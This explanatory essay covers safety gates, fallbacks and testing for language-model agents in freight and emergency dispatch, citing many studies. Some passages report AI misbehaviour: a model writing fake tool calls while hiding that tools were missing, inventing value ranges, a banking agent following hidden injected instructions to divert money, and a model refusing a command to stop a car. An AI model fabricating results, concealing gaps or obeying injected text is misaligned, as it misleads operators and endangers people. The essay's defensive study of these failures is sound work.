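Some systems instead search the model's output for signs of fabrication. In *AgentAM*, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026) tested such a filter on an assistant that helps engineers choose the laser power and speed for metal 3D printing. The assistant uses Claude Opus 4.5 to answer their questions and normally gets its predictions from tools.

The researchers took the tools away but kept the original prompt, which required the model to use tools for every number. In 80.4% of 725 runs, the model wrote a fake tool call as ordinary text, and it never mentioned that the tools were missing. When no tool has returned a usable result, the filter blocks any answer that contains either text resembling a tool call or certain measurements in the units the tools use. It blocked 620 of 755 answers, including all 612 with fake tool calls, and none of 29 legitimate answers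 that needed no tool.

With a neutral prompt that described only the assistant's role, the model stopped making fake tool calls. It still gave unsupported answers to 90% of the requests for predictions or recommendations, but in ordinary sentences, and the filter blocked only 12% of the answers. When the prompt also told the model to admit when no tool was available, the filter blocked 11%.

Under the neutral prompt, the filter with more patterns caught 62% of the answers that hid the lack of a model, up from 14%. Under the prompt with the extra instruction, it caught only 11% of such answers, because most gave a verdict in words instead of a number. A rule against verdicts would also have blocked 17 of the 29 legitimate answers. All these tests used saved answers from one model.

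A filter that looks for a number followed by "t" would catch "the cargo is 22 t" but miss "light enough for the short bridge". The gate checks the proposed action and the records behind it, so it doesn't have to interpret either phrase.

However, people also act on text. If the model can send free-form messages, a driver who reads "the short bridge is fine" may take that bridge even though the route in the system has not changed. Yu and colleagues exclude what an agent says from their gate's scope. A dispatch office should therefore treat a message to a driver as an action, and send route instructions only from a template that software fills in after the gate has approved the route. A text filter can still serve as an extra alarm on the model's conversations with dispatchers.

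The printing study also gives a reason to state the limit in every refusal. When an engineer entered a power or speed outside the permitted range, the tool moved it to the nearest permitted value and reported the change, but not the range. The model then made up a range in 8 of 50 answers. After the researchers added the real range to the tool's reply, the model gave it correctly in all 50 answers. A dispatch gate should not adjust values this way, since lowering a recorded weight from 45 t to 44 t would satisfy a check while the truck still weighed 45 t.

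### Where layered rules still leak

A system can combine several kinds of rules so that one catches what another misses. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in CareConnect, an assistant that uses GPT-4o to book hospital appointments. A pattern filter checks each patient's message before it reaches the model. If the filter detects an emergency or a request for medical advice or a diagnosis, it sends a fixed reply instead of passing the message to the model. Schemas then check the form of each tool call, and a further check compares the call with stored data.

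CareConnect passed 144 of 150 safety tests, or 96.0%. Hasan and colleagues do not explain the six failures. The pattern filter is one likely cause, because it recognises only anticipated wording. It may match "chest pain" but not "it feels like someone is standing on me". In dispatch, a filter for "overweight" would miss a driver's message that says "bit heavy today".

A valid value can also be wrong. The model got 179 of 3,462 tool calls wrong, and according to the paper the checks caught every error before it reached the database. But 56 of the full set of 680 scenarios failed, and 11 of those involved ambiguous dates, such as "next Friday" in a message sent on a Thursday. Only the patient can say which Friday they meant, and if the wrong one has a free appointment, the booking passes both the schema check and the check against stored data.

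The final check uses a saved copy of the data, which may be out of date. The rarer failures included cases in which two users competed for the same appointment.

Adding layers helps only if they miss different errors. If each of three layers misses 10% of errors independently, one error in 1,000 gets past all of them. If all three miss the same 10%, such as valid dates that nobody intended, one in ten gets through. Hasan and colleagues did not measure the layers separately, so the 96.0% does not show how much each layer contributed. All their patients and conversations were synthetic, so it also does not show how the system would perform in a real hospital.

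### What no gate can catch

A gate enforces only the rules it contains. If nobody has entered a height limit, it will release a truck too tall for a tunnel. Yu and colleagues also tested their gate on a banking agent that read documents with hidden instructions to divert money. The gate refused every payment to the attacker's account in 288 trials. But in 8 of them, the agent sent the money to someone the customer had paid before, which the written policy allowed. A forged email could exploit the same gap in a dispatch system by redirecting a load to another of the customer's regular depots.

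Starting from a published list of hazards can reduce the number of forgotten rules. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a robot gate that begins with a hazard analysis and bases its framework on two international safety standards, ISO 13482 and ISO 12100. Some rules still cannot be written as tests on stored data. A rule against sending out a driver who sounds exhausted, for example, requires human judgement. Reddy and colleagues exclude such policies, along with those that need legal interpretation.

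Suppose the loaded truck weighs 41 t, but the weighbridge reads 5 t too low. The gate receives 36 t from a permitted source with a recent timestamp, and every check for the short route passes. The robot experiments did not test this kind of error. Their search faults were a corrupted position and a missing one, both of which software can recognise as unusable. A wrong position inside the permitted area would have sent the rover to the wrong place.

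Comparing a value with a second source makes such errors easier to find. If the delivery note lists 27 t and the weighbridge implies 22 t, the check can block the action until someone explains the difference. The comparison fails when both figures come from the same source, for instance because a clerk copied the weighbridge reading onto the note.

Conditions can change between the check and the action. Two dispatchers may assign the same truck within a second of each other, and each check may find it free. The gate can prevent this for data in its own database by locking the truck's record until it has both checked and changed it. A lock can't prevent changes outside the database. If an engineer closes a bridge on the route ten minutes after the truck leaves, the journey is unsafe even though the gate's decision was correct.

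The operator can shorten that interval. The forum post's design gives every approval an expiry time, so permission to use the short route could lapse after 30 minutes unless the gate renews it with current data. Checks also have to continue during the journey. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) distinguishes a validator, which checks a plan before use, from a runtime monitor, which works while the plan is carried out and hands control to a fallback when the system nears a violation. For this truck, the monitor would watch for closures and switch the driver to the long route. After the junction, the long route is no longer available and the truck has to stop before the bridge, so the system needs a working connection to tell the driver to stop.

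## What happens after a refusal

When the gate refuses the short route, the truck stays off the 40 t bridge, but the hospital still needs its medicines. Someone has to find out the cargo weight, choose another route or warn the hospital of a delay. If nobody has that job, the refusal can do as much harm as an agent that halts without telling anyone.

Lindberg and Christiansson (2026) encountered a version of this problem in *Evaluating LLM Adaptation Strategies in Physical Security Operations*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology that simulates the dispatch of security guards to alarms in Gothenburg. One of the dispatch programs, which followed fixed rules and used no language model, could queue the same guard for two alarms, and the second entry then overwrote the first. The program made decisions only when a new alarm came in or a guard became free, so a dropped alarm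 was not reconsidered until a later event. In the heaviest test, 11 of 300 alarms were still open at the end, probably because of this fault.

A refused order can get lost in the same way. Each refusal therefore needs an owner, a deadline, and a timer that brings the order up again even if nothing else happens.

### When the system can stop and when it can't

A truck at the depot can wait for an hour while someone looks for its cargo weight. The delay may be expensive, but the parked truck endangers nobody on the road. An ambulance service, however, often has to send a vehicle and ask questions while it is on its way.

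| Fallback | Truck at the depot | Emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the missing fact | Hold the truck and ask the shipper | Keep questioning the caller while the ambulance drives |
| Use an existing rule-based procedure | Send the truck over the weighbridge | Follow the call centre's standard questions and priorities |
| Choose the option that is safe for every possible value | Take the long route, if it meets the deadline | Send the response for the most serious plausible case |
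| Hand over to a person | Give the order to a dispatcher, with a deadline | Leave the decision to the dispatcher on the line |

The most cautious response for an ambulance service is to send a vehicle as a precaution, but that vehicle is then unavailable for the next patient.

A truck can safely wait at a depot or a rest area, but not in a motorway lane. If it carries medicines that need cooling, they may spoil while it waits. An operator should therefore specify, for each stage of a job, where the vehicle can stop and for how long.

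A rule-based procedure isn't necessarily worse than the language model that replaces it. In Lindberg and Christiansson's main tests, guards took an average of 10.3 minutes to reach alarms under fixed rules and 13.3 minutes under the fastest of three language-model methods. The researchers used only one model for dispatch and ran each scenario twice, but the result is a reason to keep the old procedure in working order after introducing a model.

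### What a refusal message contains

Suppose it is 10:00, truck T-17 will reach the junction at 10:15, and the hospital now needs its medicines by 14:00. As in the solver example with a 4-hour deadline, only the short route is fast enough (3 hours from the truck's present position, against 5 for the long one), and the cargo weight is unknown. The dispatcher could receive this message:

| Part of the message | Truck T-17 at 10:00 |
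|---|---|
| Missing fact | Cargo weight of order 4471 |
| Decision it blocks | Short route over the 40 t bridge |
| Last known value and its age | None for this load; last search of the records at 09:58 |
| Who can supply it | The shipper's loading office, or the driver from the delivery note |
| Time left | 15 minutes, or 60 if the truck waits at the rest area before the junction |
| What would change the decision | A documented cargo weight of 26 t or less |
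| If nobody answers | At 11:00 the truck takes the long route and arrives at about 15:45 |

Ordinary software can fill in every row from the records and a list of contacts. If the missing fact were the truck's position, the third row would give the last recorded location and its age, 47 minutes. The customer's usual load of 22 t doesn't belong in that row, because it describes other shipments and a hurried dispatcher might copy it into the weight field.

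*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) argues that any result an agent hands back to a person should include the condition that would reverse it. The dispatcher can then see that one phone call could open the short route. But the person who supplies the weight shouldn't see the condition. A driver who is asked "Is it under 26 t?" knows which answer ends the wait, so the question should be "What weight does the delivery note list?" The language model can translate this question into the driver's language.

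The last row needs as much thought as the others. Silence must never count as approval of the short route. The default here protects the bridge but misses the deadline, so the hospital should hear about the possible delay at 10:00, while it still has time to borrow supplies. If no answer comes, the truck arrives 45 minutes later than if it had taken the long route straight away, so a dispatcher who knows that this shipper never answers before noon should not wait.

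If the driver reads 24 t from the delivery note, the dispatcher enters the figure with its source, and the gate runs all its checks again. The gross weight comes to 38 t, so the truck can take the short route unless something else has changed.

### A hundred referrals a day

Suppose a haulier handles 2,000 orders a day and the system refers 5% of them to a person. At three minutes each, those 100 referrals take five hours of work a day.

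Referrals won't arrive evenly. If 40 arrive between 7:00 and 9:00, at three minutes each, they take up one dispatcher's entire two hours. A dispatcher can finish only five in 15 minutes, so if six trucks are all 15 minutes from a junction, at least one gets its answer too late.

Software can send the routine questions and involve a person only when the shipper doesn't answer. If shippers answer 70 of the 100 questions in time, the remaining 30 referrals take an hour and a half. An operator should also look for recurring gaps. If half the missing weights belong to two customers, calling them may save more time than adding a dispatcher. Requiring a weight on their booking form, though, could encourage them to invent one.

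The operator could also reduce referrals by accepting less certain estimates. In applying the cost rule described earlier, the operator should then count against refusing both the three minutes of staff time and the chance that a busy dispatcher overlooks an important referral.

### Approving without checking

Suppose 95 of the 100 referrals concern trucks that turn out to be light enough for their routes. All 100 refusals may have been justified, because nobody knew the weights, but 95 of them look like false alarms to the dispatcher. Unjustified refusals, such as those where the weight was already in the records, add real false alarms to these.

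If the screen has an "approve" button, the dispatcher may start pressing it without checking. At ten seconds per referral, the day's handling time falls from five hours to about 17 minutes, and the five overweight trucks leave with the others. A sudden fall in handling time can therefore be a sign that the dispatcher has stopped checking.

People who hear too many false alarms respond less often to every alarm, an effect called alert fatigue. Lindberg and Christiansson cite hospital research in which nurses' response rate roughly matched how reliable they thought the alarms were. When they thought the alarms were 90% reliable, they responded to about 90% of them. If dispatchers behaved the same way, they would ignore nearly every refusal from the airline baggage gate described earlier, which was right in only 2 of 42 cases.

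Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between the resulting errors of following wrong advice and missing a problem that the system did not flag. A dispatcher could make either error, by accepting a weight that the system suggests or by assuming that every truck it didn't refuse is safe.

Effort and workload both affect how well people check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that people skip independent checks especially often under heavy mental load, such as that of a dispatcher handling 40 referrals in two hours.

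*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared samples from the US Military Academy and the general public in a task where people identified something themselves before seeing advice from an AI system. The rate of switching to wrong advice was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Both rates are fairly low, possibly because everyone had to commit to an answer first. *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding before seeing the advice reduces over-reliance.

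*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same order. It also recommends a manageable workload, written reasons for both agreeing and disagreeing, and audits of a sample of agreements. In a dispatch office, the form after a refusal should ask for the cargo weight and its source, such as a weighbridge ticket number, and have no "approve" button. If a validated estimator has produced a figure, the form should show it only after the dispatcher has entered the documented weight.

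A long explanation may not help. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the system's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A photograph of the delivery note next to the weight field makes checking easy. Most of this research concerns people who receive advice, so explanations may have different effects when a system refuses and offers no answer.

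### Two trials in emergency call centres

Emergency services have tested automated support on real calls, using specialised prediction software rather than language models. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues studied a program in Copenhagen that listened to calls and estimated every second the probability that the patient's heart had stopped (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). When the program detected a possible cardiac arrest, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

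The main comparison covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the program had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They were no faster with the alert, although it appeared about 20 seconds before they typically recognised the arrest. The program detected 85.0% of all arrests in the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers, but about 82% of its alerts were false.

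Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not act on the alerts, and regret not training the dispatchers more. The false alerts are a plausible reason, but the trial can't confirm this because it did not vary their number. It is also unclear whether dispatchers were right to ignore the alerts. The researchers calculate that acting on every alert would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest, but only a 2.7% increase in lights-and-sirens journeys overall.

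The program also missed a quarter of all calls during the trial because its servers were too small. When no alert appeared, dispatchers did not know whether the program had found nothing, the alert had been hidden for the trial, or the program was down. In normal use, the screen should show when such a program is not running, so that nobody takes an outage to mean that it found no problem.

In a Swedish trial, dispatchers did follow the software. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 situations in which several low-priority patients were waiting and an ambulance became available. The software marked the patient it rated as most at risk, in red if its confidence was high and orange if it was low. The ambulance went to the patient with the worst vital signs, or one tied for worst, in 68.3% of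 situations with the marker and 62.5% without it. The result is fragile. Some vital signs were missing and were filled in by a random process, and repeating that process could make the result no longer statistically significant.

The colours made almost no difference to what dispatchers did. They followed 81.7% of the red markers and 80.3% of the orange ones, although the red ones were right more often (78.5% of the time versus 67.4%). For the truck, this suggests that showing "22 t" in orange would not make a dispatcher cautious enough, and that the system should leave the number out.

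Spangler and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the software had decided the high-confidence cases and the dispatchers the rest. Referring the uncertain cases to people would have barely lowered accuracy, from 72.2% when always following the software to 71.8%. However, the dispatchers had already seen the software's choice in those cases. The trial included only patients with complete call records, so it does not show how well staff or software handle missing data.

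The Copenhagen alerts appeared unprompted during a call, whereas the Swedish dispatchers pressed a button to request a comparison when they had an ambulance to assign. This may help explain why the Swedish dispatchers followed the software more. If so, dispatchers will pay more attention to a refusal that appears while they are choosing a route than to one that interrupts another task. But the two trials also differed in the urgency of the calls and the kind of decision, so this is only a hypothesis.

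### Language models in simulated dispatch

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only the Copenhagen and Swedish trials were randomised. Two studies used a language model as the main system, both with invented cases.

In one study, GPT-4o mini agreed with paramedics on 76.5% of priority decisions, and on 93.8% of those where the paramedics were unanimous. The model therefore differed from them most often when they also disagreed with each other, and handing over to a person would be most useful in those cases.

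*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play both caller and dispatcher in 100 calls based on 50 hospital records. Four physicians judged that the simulated dispatcher contacted the right services in 94% of calls and gave advice in 91%. Some simulated callers had limited English, but all of them answered from a prepared case, and a real caller may not know the answer.

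Lindberg and Christiansson's thesis comes closer to ordinary dispatch, but none of the dispatch tests it describes removes a fact the model needs. In one test, no guard has the keys to a building, and the correct response is to send someone to check the outside. The system has a list of who holds which keys, so no information is missing. A comparable test of missing data would delete that list and check whether the model requests it.

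The thesis shows why an operator can't judge a system by its refusals alone. When the model had instructions but no worked examples, the simulator rejected its proposed actions 18.9% of the time. Lindberg and Christiansson expect this would make operators stop trusting it. With examples, the rate fell to 1.8%. But under heavy load, the version with examples kept sending guards to new alarms before they had reached the old ones. The simulator accepted these instructions because each one was valid, even though some alarms never got a guard.

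None of these trials and simulations tests what happens after a language model refuses in live dispatch. Lee and colleagues recommend fallback procedures for uncertain predictions, incomplete audio, outages, and disagreements between dispatcher and model, but going by their descriptions, none of the 18 studies they reviewed tested one. Their review covers only medical emergencies and excludes preprints and conference papers, so someone may have run such a trial in freight or published one elsewhere.

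## Testing the constraints and meeting the law

To find out whether its dispatch system leaves gaps in the data unfilled, an operator has to create some gaps and see what the system does with them. Engineers call this fault injection.

### Removing one fact at a time

Testing starts with a complete case from past records, such as truck T-17 with 19.4 t of cargo and a four-minute-old position. The testers copy the case and change one fact to create a gap. They then run both versions through the whole system, from the incoming email to the driver's instruction, which goes to a test account. If the system handles the complete version and refuses the altered one, the gap caused the refusal. *AgentAbstain* pairs its tasks on the same principle.

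| Change to the case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Delete the cargo weight | Refuse the short route, allow the long one |
| Replace the weight with a redaction marker and keep the status "ok" | The same |
| Make the position 47 minutes old | Treat the position as missing |
| Add a delivery note that lists 27 t | Ask the dispatcher which figure is right |
| Enter the weight as 19.4 without a unit | Reject the weight |
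| Disconnect the fleet database | Refuse every release |

Testers should write down the correct result before each run. Some missing data shouldn't stop the truck, so a system that refuses the long route in the first row also fails the test.

A test that deletes a fact from the model's input has to delete every copy of it. If the weight is still in an email attachment, a model that finds it there and reports it has behaved correctly. Using an unusual figure for the weight, such as 19.4 t, helps to distinguish a copied value from a guess such as 22 t.

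Random deletions also miss gaps that are themselves informative, such as weights that are missing because drivers of heavy trucks avoid the weighbridge. The test set should therefore include real gaps from the operator's logs, preferably ones where someone later established the true value.

The test software should record the model's output, the gate's decision and any message that leaves the system. Without these records, testers can't tell whether a truck stayed where it was because the model reported the missing data or because the gate blocked the model's estimate.

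### Four rates that belong together

The results give four figures:

- The fabrication rate is the share of cases with a gap in which the model states a value that no source supports.
- The false refusal rate is the share of cases the system should have handled but refused.
- The share handled is the proportion of all cases in which the system acts without a person.
- The unsafe action rate is the share of cases with a gap in which the system carries out an action that the records don't justify. The action counts even if the guess behind it happens to be right.

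Each of these can look excellent in a bad system. Suppose an operator tests four systems on 1,000 pairs, and every gap is one that should stop the action. In this invented example, a fabricated value always leads to an action unless a gate blocks it:

| System | Fabrication | False refusal | Share handled | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Model that sometimes guesses, no gate | 14% | 1% | 56.5% | 14% |
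| Same model with a gate | 14% | 3% | 48.5% | 0% |
| Very cautious model, no gate | 1% | 30% | 35.5% | 1% |

The system that refuses everything has perfect scores for fabrication and unsafe actions. The guessing model without a gate handles the largest share of cases, but only half the cases had all their facts, so any share above 50% must include cases it should have refused.

Half the test cases have gaps, far more than in daily work. If a haulier has 2,000 orders a day and 100 have gaps, the guessing model without a gate sends out 14 trucks a day on made-up figures. The cautious model sends out one, but it refuses 570 of the 1,900 complete orders. At three minutes each, those refusals would take more than 28 hours of staff time a day.

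### How much a clean test run proves

Surgeons faced the same statistical problem when some of them reported that no patient had died in a series of operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that if an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

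The rule follows from the chance of a lucky run. If a system fails at a rate p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Therefore, 3,000 clean tests support a claim that the system fails in at most 0.1% of cases. A claim of at most 1 failure in 100,000 cases needs about 300,000 clean tests.

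At ten seconds per test, one computer could run 300,000 tests in about five weeks. Finding that many different, realistic cases is harder. A haulier with 100 data gaps a day would need more than eight years to collect them.

Each failure raises the number of tests needed to support the same claim. To claim a failure rate below 0.1%, the operator needs about 4,700 tests if one fails and 6,300 if two fail. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with software that learns to control machines, recommends adding tests in stages as long as the target still looks reachable. This saves effort, but the ordinary bound assumes that the number of tests was fixed in advance. An operator who keeps testing until the figures look good will get a bound that is too optimistic. If engineers repair the fault instead, they have a new system and must restart the count from zero.

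Comparing two versions also takes more tests than people expect. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how far a clean result should shift the odds between two possible failure rates. With 520 clean tests, the odds that a system fails in 1 case in 100 rather than 1 in 200 fall to about 7% of their initial value. For 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000, they fall only to 77%. An operator who wants to show that a new prompt has halved a fabrication rate of 0.1% would need about 4,600 clean tests to shift the odds tenfold.

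Harder tests give more evidence per run. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a bad system fails a test 90% of the time and a good one 10%, so a single pass cuts the odds that a system is bad to a ninth of their earlier value. A dispatch test of this kind might delete the weight but keep a sentence about last week's 22 t load, making the model more likely to reuse that figure. The failure rate on such tests is a poor estimate of the rate in daily work, so the operator should report the two separately.

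### Repeated tests and new model versions

The 3/n rule counts independent tests. If testers take 100 cases and run each one 30 times, they have 3,000 runs, but the runs of one case tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of tests,

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs per case and ρ measures how strongly those runs agree, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. With ρ at 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 194 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. With ρ at 1, they are worth 100 tests and the bound is 3%. Near-copies of one email, with only the company name changed, have much the same effect.

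Readers can easily confuse the counts in AI companies' published results. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic figure counted tasks that each allowed 30 attempts. Neither number can be used as n in the formula. If a result is reported as 0% without the number of tests or the rounding rule, there may still have been failures. An operator should ask a supplier for the number of different cases, the runs per case and the number of failures.

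Repeating each test case is worthwhile because a language model can give different answers to the same input. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of when models refuse, ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 times on each prompt. A single run agreed with the majority of the 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs agreed 95% of the time. But a majority vote is too lenient for dispatch, because a case would pass even if the system sent an overweight truck in one run out of 20. Testers should count every unsafe run instead.

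Changing the model invalidates all test results that depend on its behavior. The 3,000 clean tests apply only to one model with one prompt and one set of settings, and the earlier evidence showed that the same instruction can help one model and harm another. If a provider replaces its model every few months, an operator may never finish 300,000 tests on one version. The contract should fix the model version and require the provider to give notice of changes, and the operator should repeat the full test set before switching. Tests of the gate alone remain valid as long as its code, rules and data formats stay the same.

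### Failure-rate targets in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for the safety of electrical and programmable equipment, such as the automatic shutdown system of a chemical plant. It defines four safety integrity levels. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by an industry group, lists the levels for equipment that rarely has to act. The last column applies the 3/n rule to the least demanding claim in each range:

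| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Clean tests for the weakest claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

The best result in the tool-failure study, 6 dishonest answers in 688 tests, doesn't qualify for level 2, although the rate of 0.87% seems to fall within it. The 95% upper bound is about 1.7%, which is too high for level 2, and the test cases came from fictional companies. More importantly, counting a language model's errors can't establish any level, because the levels' probabilities cover random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. Software fails because of design mistakes, which the standard addresses by prescribing how engineers must specify, write and check the software.

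The table also doesn't suit a gate that blocks guesses every day. For equipment in frequent use, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and level 1, the lowest, requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the guessing model above produces 14 fabricated weights a day, the gate has to stop about 58,000 of them in that time. To support level 1 by testing alone, an operator would need about 175,000 tests without a failure.

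### Resting the claim on the gate

An operator can make a much stronger case for the gate than for the model. The gate's bridge rule compares a weight with a limit, so engineers can read the code and test it with weights of 39.9 t, 40 t and 40.1 t, a missing weight, and a weight without a unit. A language model accepts any text, and nobody can list every wording that might lead it to guess.

The operator also knows little about how the model was made. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examined this problem for cars in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. A carmaker can normally trace safety software from its data to its final tests, but it has no control over the data or training of a general-purpose model. The researchers gave four models 30 spoken driving commands each in a test environment. One model refused an instruction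 to stop, and some took many seconds to answer. The experiment shows that such failures occur, but it was not designed to measure how often.

Two draft or published standards already describe placing an ordinary safety program around an AI system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers non-AI safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for a more detailed successor does too. The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that the chance of two layers failing together is easier to estimate when one of them shares nothing with the language model.

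The gate is only one part of the safety system. The 61508 Association gives an example of a plant protected by pressure sensors, a computer and shut-off valves. The first calculation, which includes some failures from shared causes, gives about one failure in 777 demands. A larger allowance for shared causes raises this to one in 717, and also allowing for imperfect inspections raises it to one in 295. The valves account for about 80% of that final risk, the sensors for about 20%, and the computer for less than 0.1%. In dispatch, the weighbridge takes the place of the sensors, and the driver who must follow the instruction takes the place of the valves. A safety claim for the gate therefore has to include evidence about the weighbridge and the driver.

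IEC is preparing a third edition of IEC 61508 to replace the 2010 edition and state more clearly how the standard applies to AI. The draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, covers one class of AI software directly and a second only together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. IEC lists voting on part 7 of the new edition as closing on 13 November 2026, and part 3 of the new specification was still at the committee stage in April 2026. Until both documents are final, an operator has no settled route for certifying a language model under IEC 61508.

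### Finding unsafe actions in advance

Fault injection tests only the gaps that somebody thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding the others before they cause an accident. It comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), and is used to identify accidents that could arise from the way parts interact, even when no part has broken.

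The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or a spoiled delivery, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. In dispatch, these are the language model, the solver, the gate, the dispatcher and the driver. For each command, the analysts ask in which of four ways it could be unsafe:

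| How a command can be unsafe | Example from dispatch |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | No ambulance leaves because the address is incomplete |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The truck gets the short route with an unknown weight |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The driver hears about a closed bridge after the junction |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Permission for the short route outlives the bridge inspection |

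The analysts then work out how each of these could happen and write a constraint to prevent it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds a second level of constraint in case the first fails. The first constraint is that the truck must not enter a bridge whose limit it might exceed. The second is that if the truck is already heading for such a bridge, the system must tell the driver to stop.

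In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) of Germany's Fraunhofer institute for cognitive systems applied STPA to engineers' use of language models in safety work. They found risks in the tool's behaviour and in how people interact with it, and they recommend validation practices and training. They did not test whether these measures work, and they studied safety engineering rather than dispatch, so a dispatch office can take from the results only a reminder to analyse the dispatcher as well as the software.

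*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a language-model tool and its surrounding software. The hazards it found include an unlogged model call and a report emailed while validation errors are still open. Both could happen in dispatch, and a test of the model's answers would not reveal them.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn the results into rules that software can enforce. In its example, an assistant moves a meeting to make room for a user's medical appointment and reveals the appointment in the email telling colleagues about the change. The analysis yields requirements to keep private details out of such emails and to notify everyone who was due to attend. Software outside the assistant then blocks some sequences of actions, requires others, allows safe ones without asking the user, and lets the user decide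 on doubtful ones. A dispatch office could block any release that lacks an accepted weight or weight range, and require that every refusal create a task for a named dispatcher.

They checked the rules with Alloy, a program that searches all possible sequences of steps up to a set length. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the assistant reschedule meetings. The check covers a simplified model of the system and assumes that all data is labeled correctly, so it complements fault injection on the real software.

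### The December 2025 guidance on operational technology

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's ASD and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (OT), joint guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies warn that language models can fabricate plausible but false data and so "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

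Operational technology (OT) means programmable systems that interact with the physical world or manage devices that do, such as industrial controls, fire control systems and systems that automate traffic flow. Software that sets railway points or steers a driverless truck would fit the definition. A haulier's dispatch program that messages human drivers is closer to the business systems where, according to CISA, operators typically use language models. The guidance is voluntary either way, but its reason for the warning applies equally to an invented cargo weight.

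The agencies recommend that a person stay involved wherever AI actively controls equipment, and that the operator be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual work. The operator should also decide in advance when to switch the AI off. In dispatch, the threshold could be any unsafe release, or a fabrication rate above the one measured in testing. Staff need to practise the manual procedure, because the agencies warn that people who rely on AI lose the skills to work without it.

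CISA recommends testing first on separate test equipment, then on realistic systems that are not in service, and only then in live operation. Suppliers should disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice, and contracts should let the operator disable AI features. Most existing AI standards address office computing, so the guidance leaves operators to decide which ones fit their equipment.

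### Emergency dispatch under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some of these practices will become legal duties. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls and AI that dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid or sets their priority. The list also covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

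An ambulance service that lets a model rank calls therefore falls under the high-risk rules. A haulage company's dispatch system probably doesn't, because dispatching trucks is different from managing road traffic. It could still fall under the Act's employment rules if it assigns jobs based on drivers' behaviour or personal traits.

The Act exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural tasks. Its introductory text gives the examples of turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting documents into categories. A non-predictive component does similar work. The exemption is harder to claim if the model's output materially influences the decision. A model that copies an address from an emergency message might qualify, while one that labels the message "low priority" probably wouldn't. A provider that relies on the exemption has to document its reasons.

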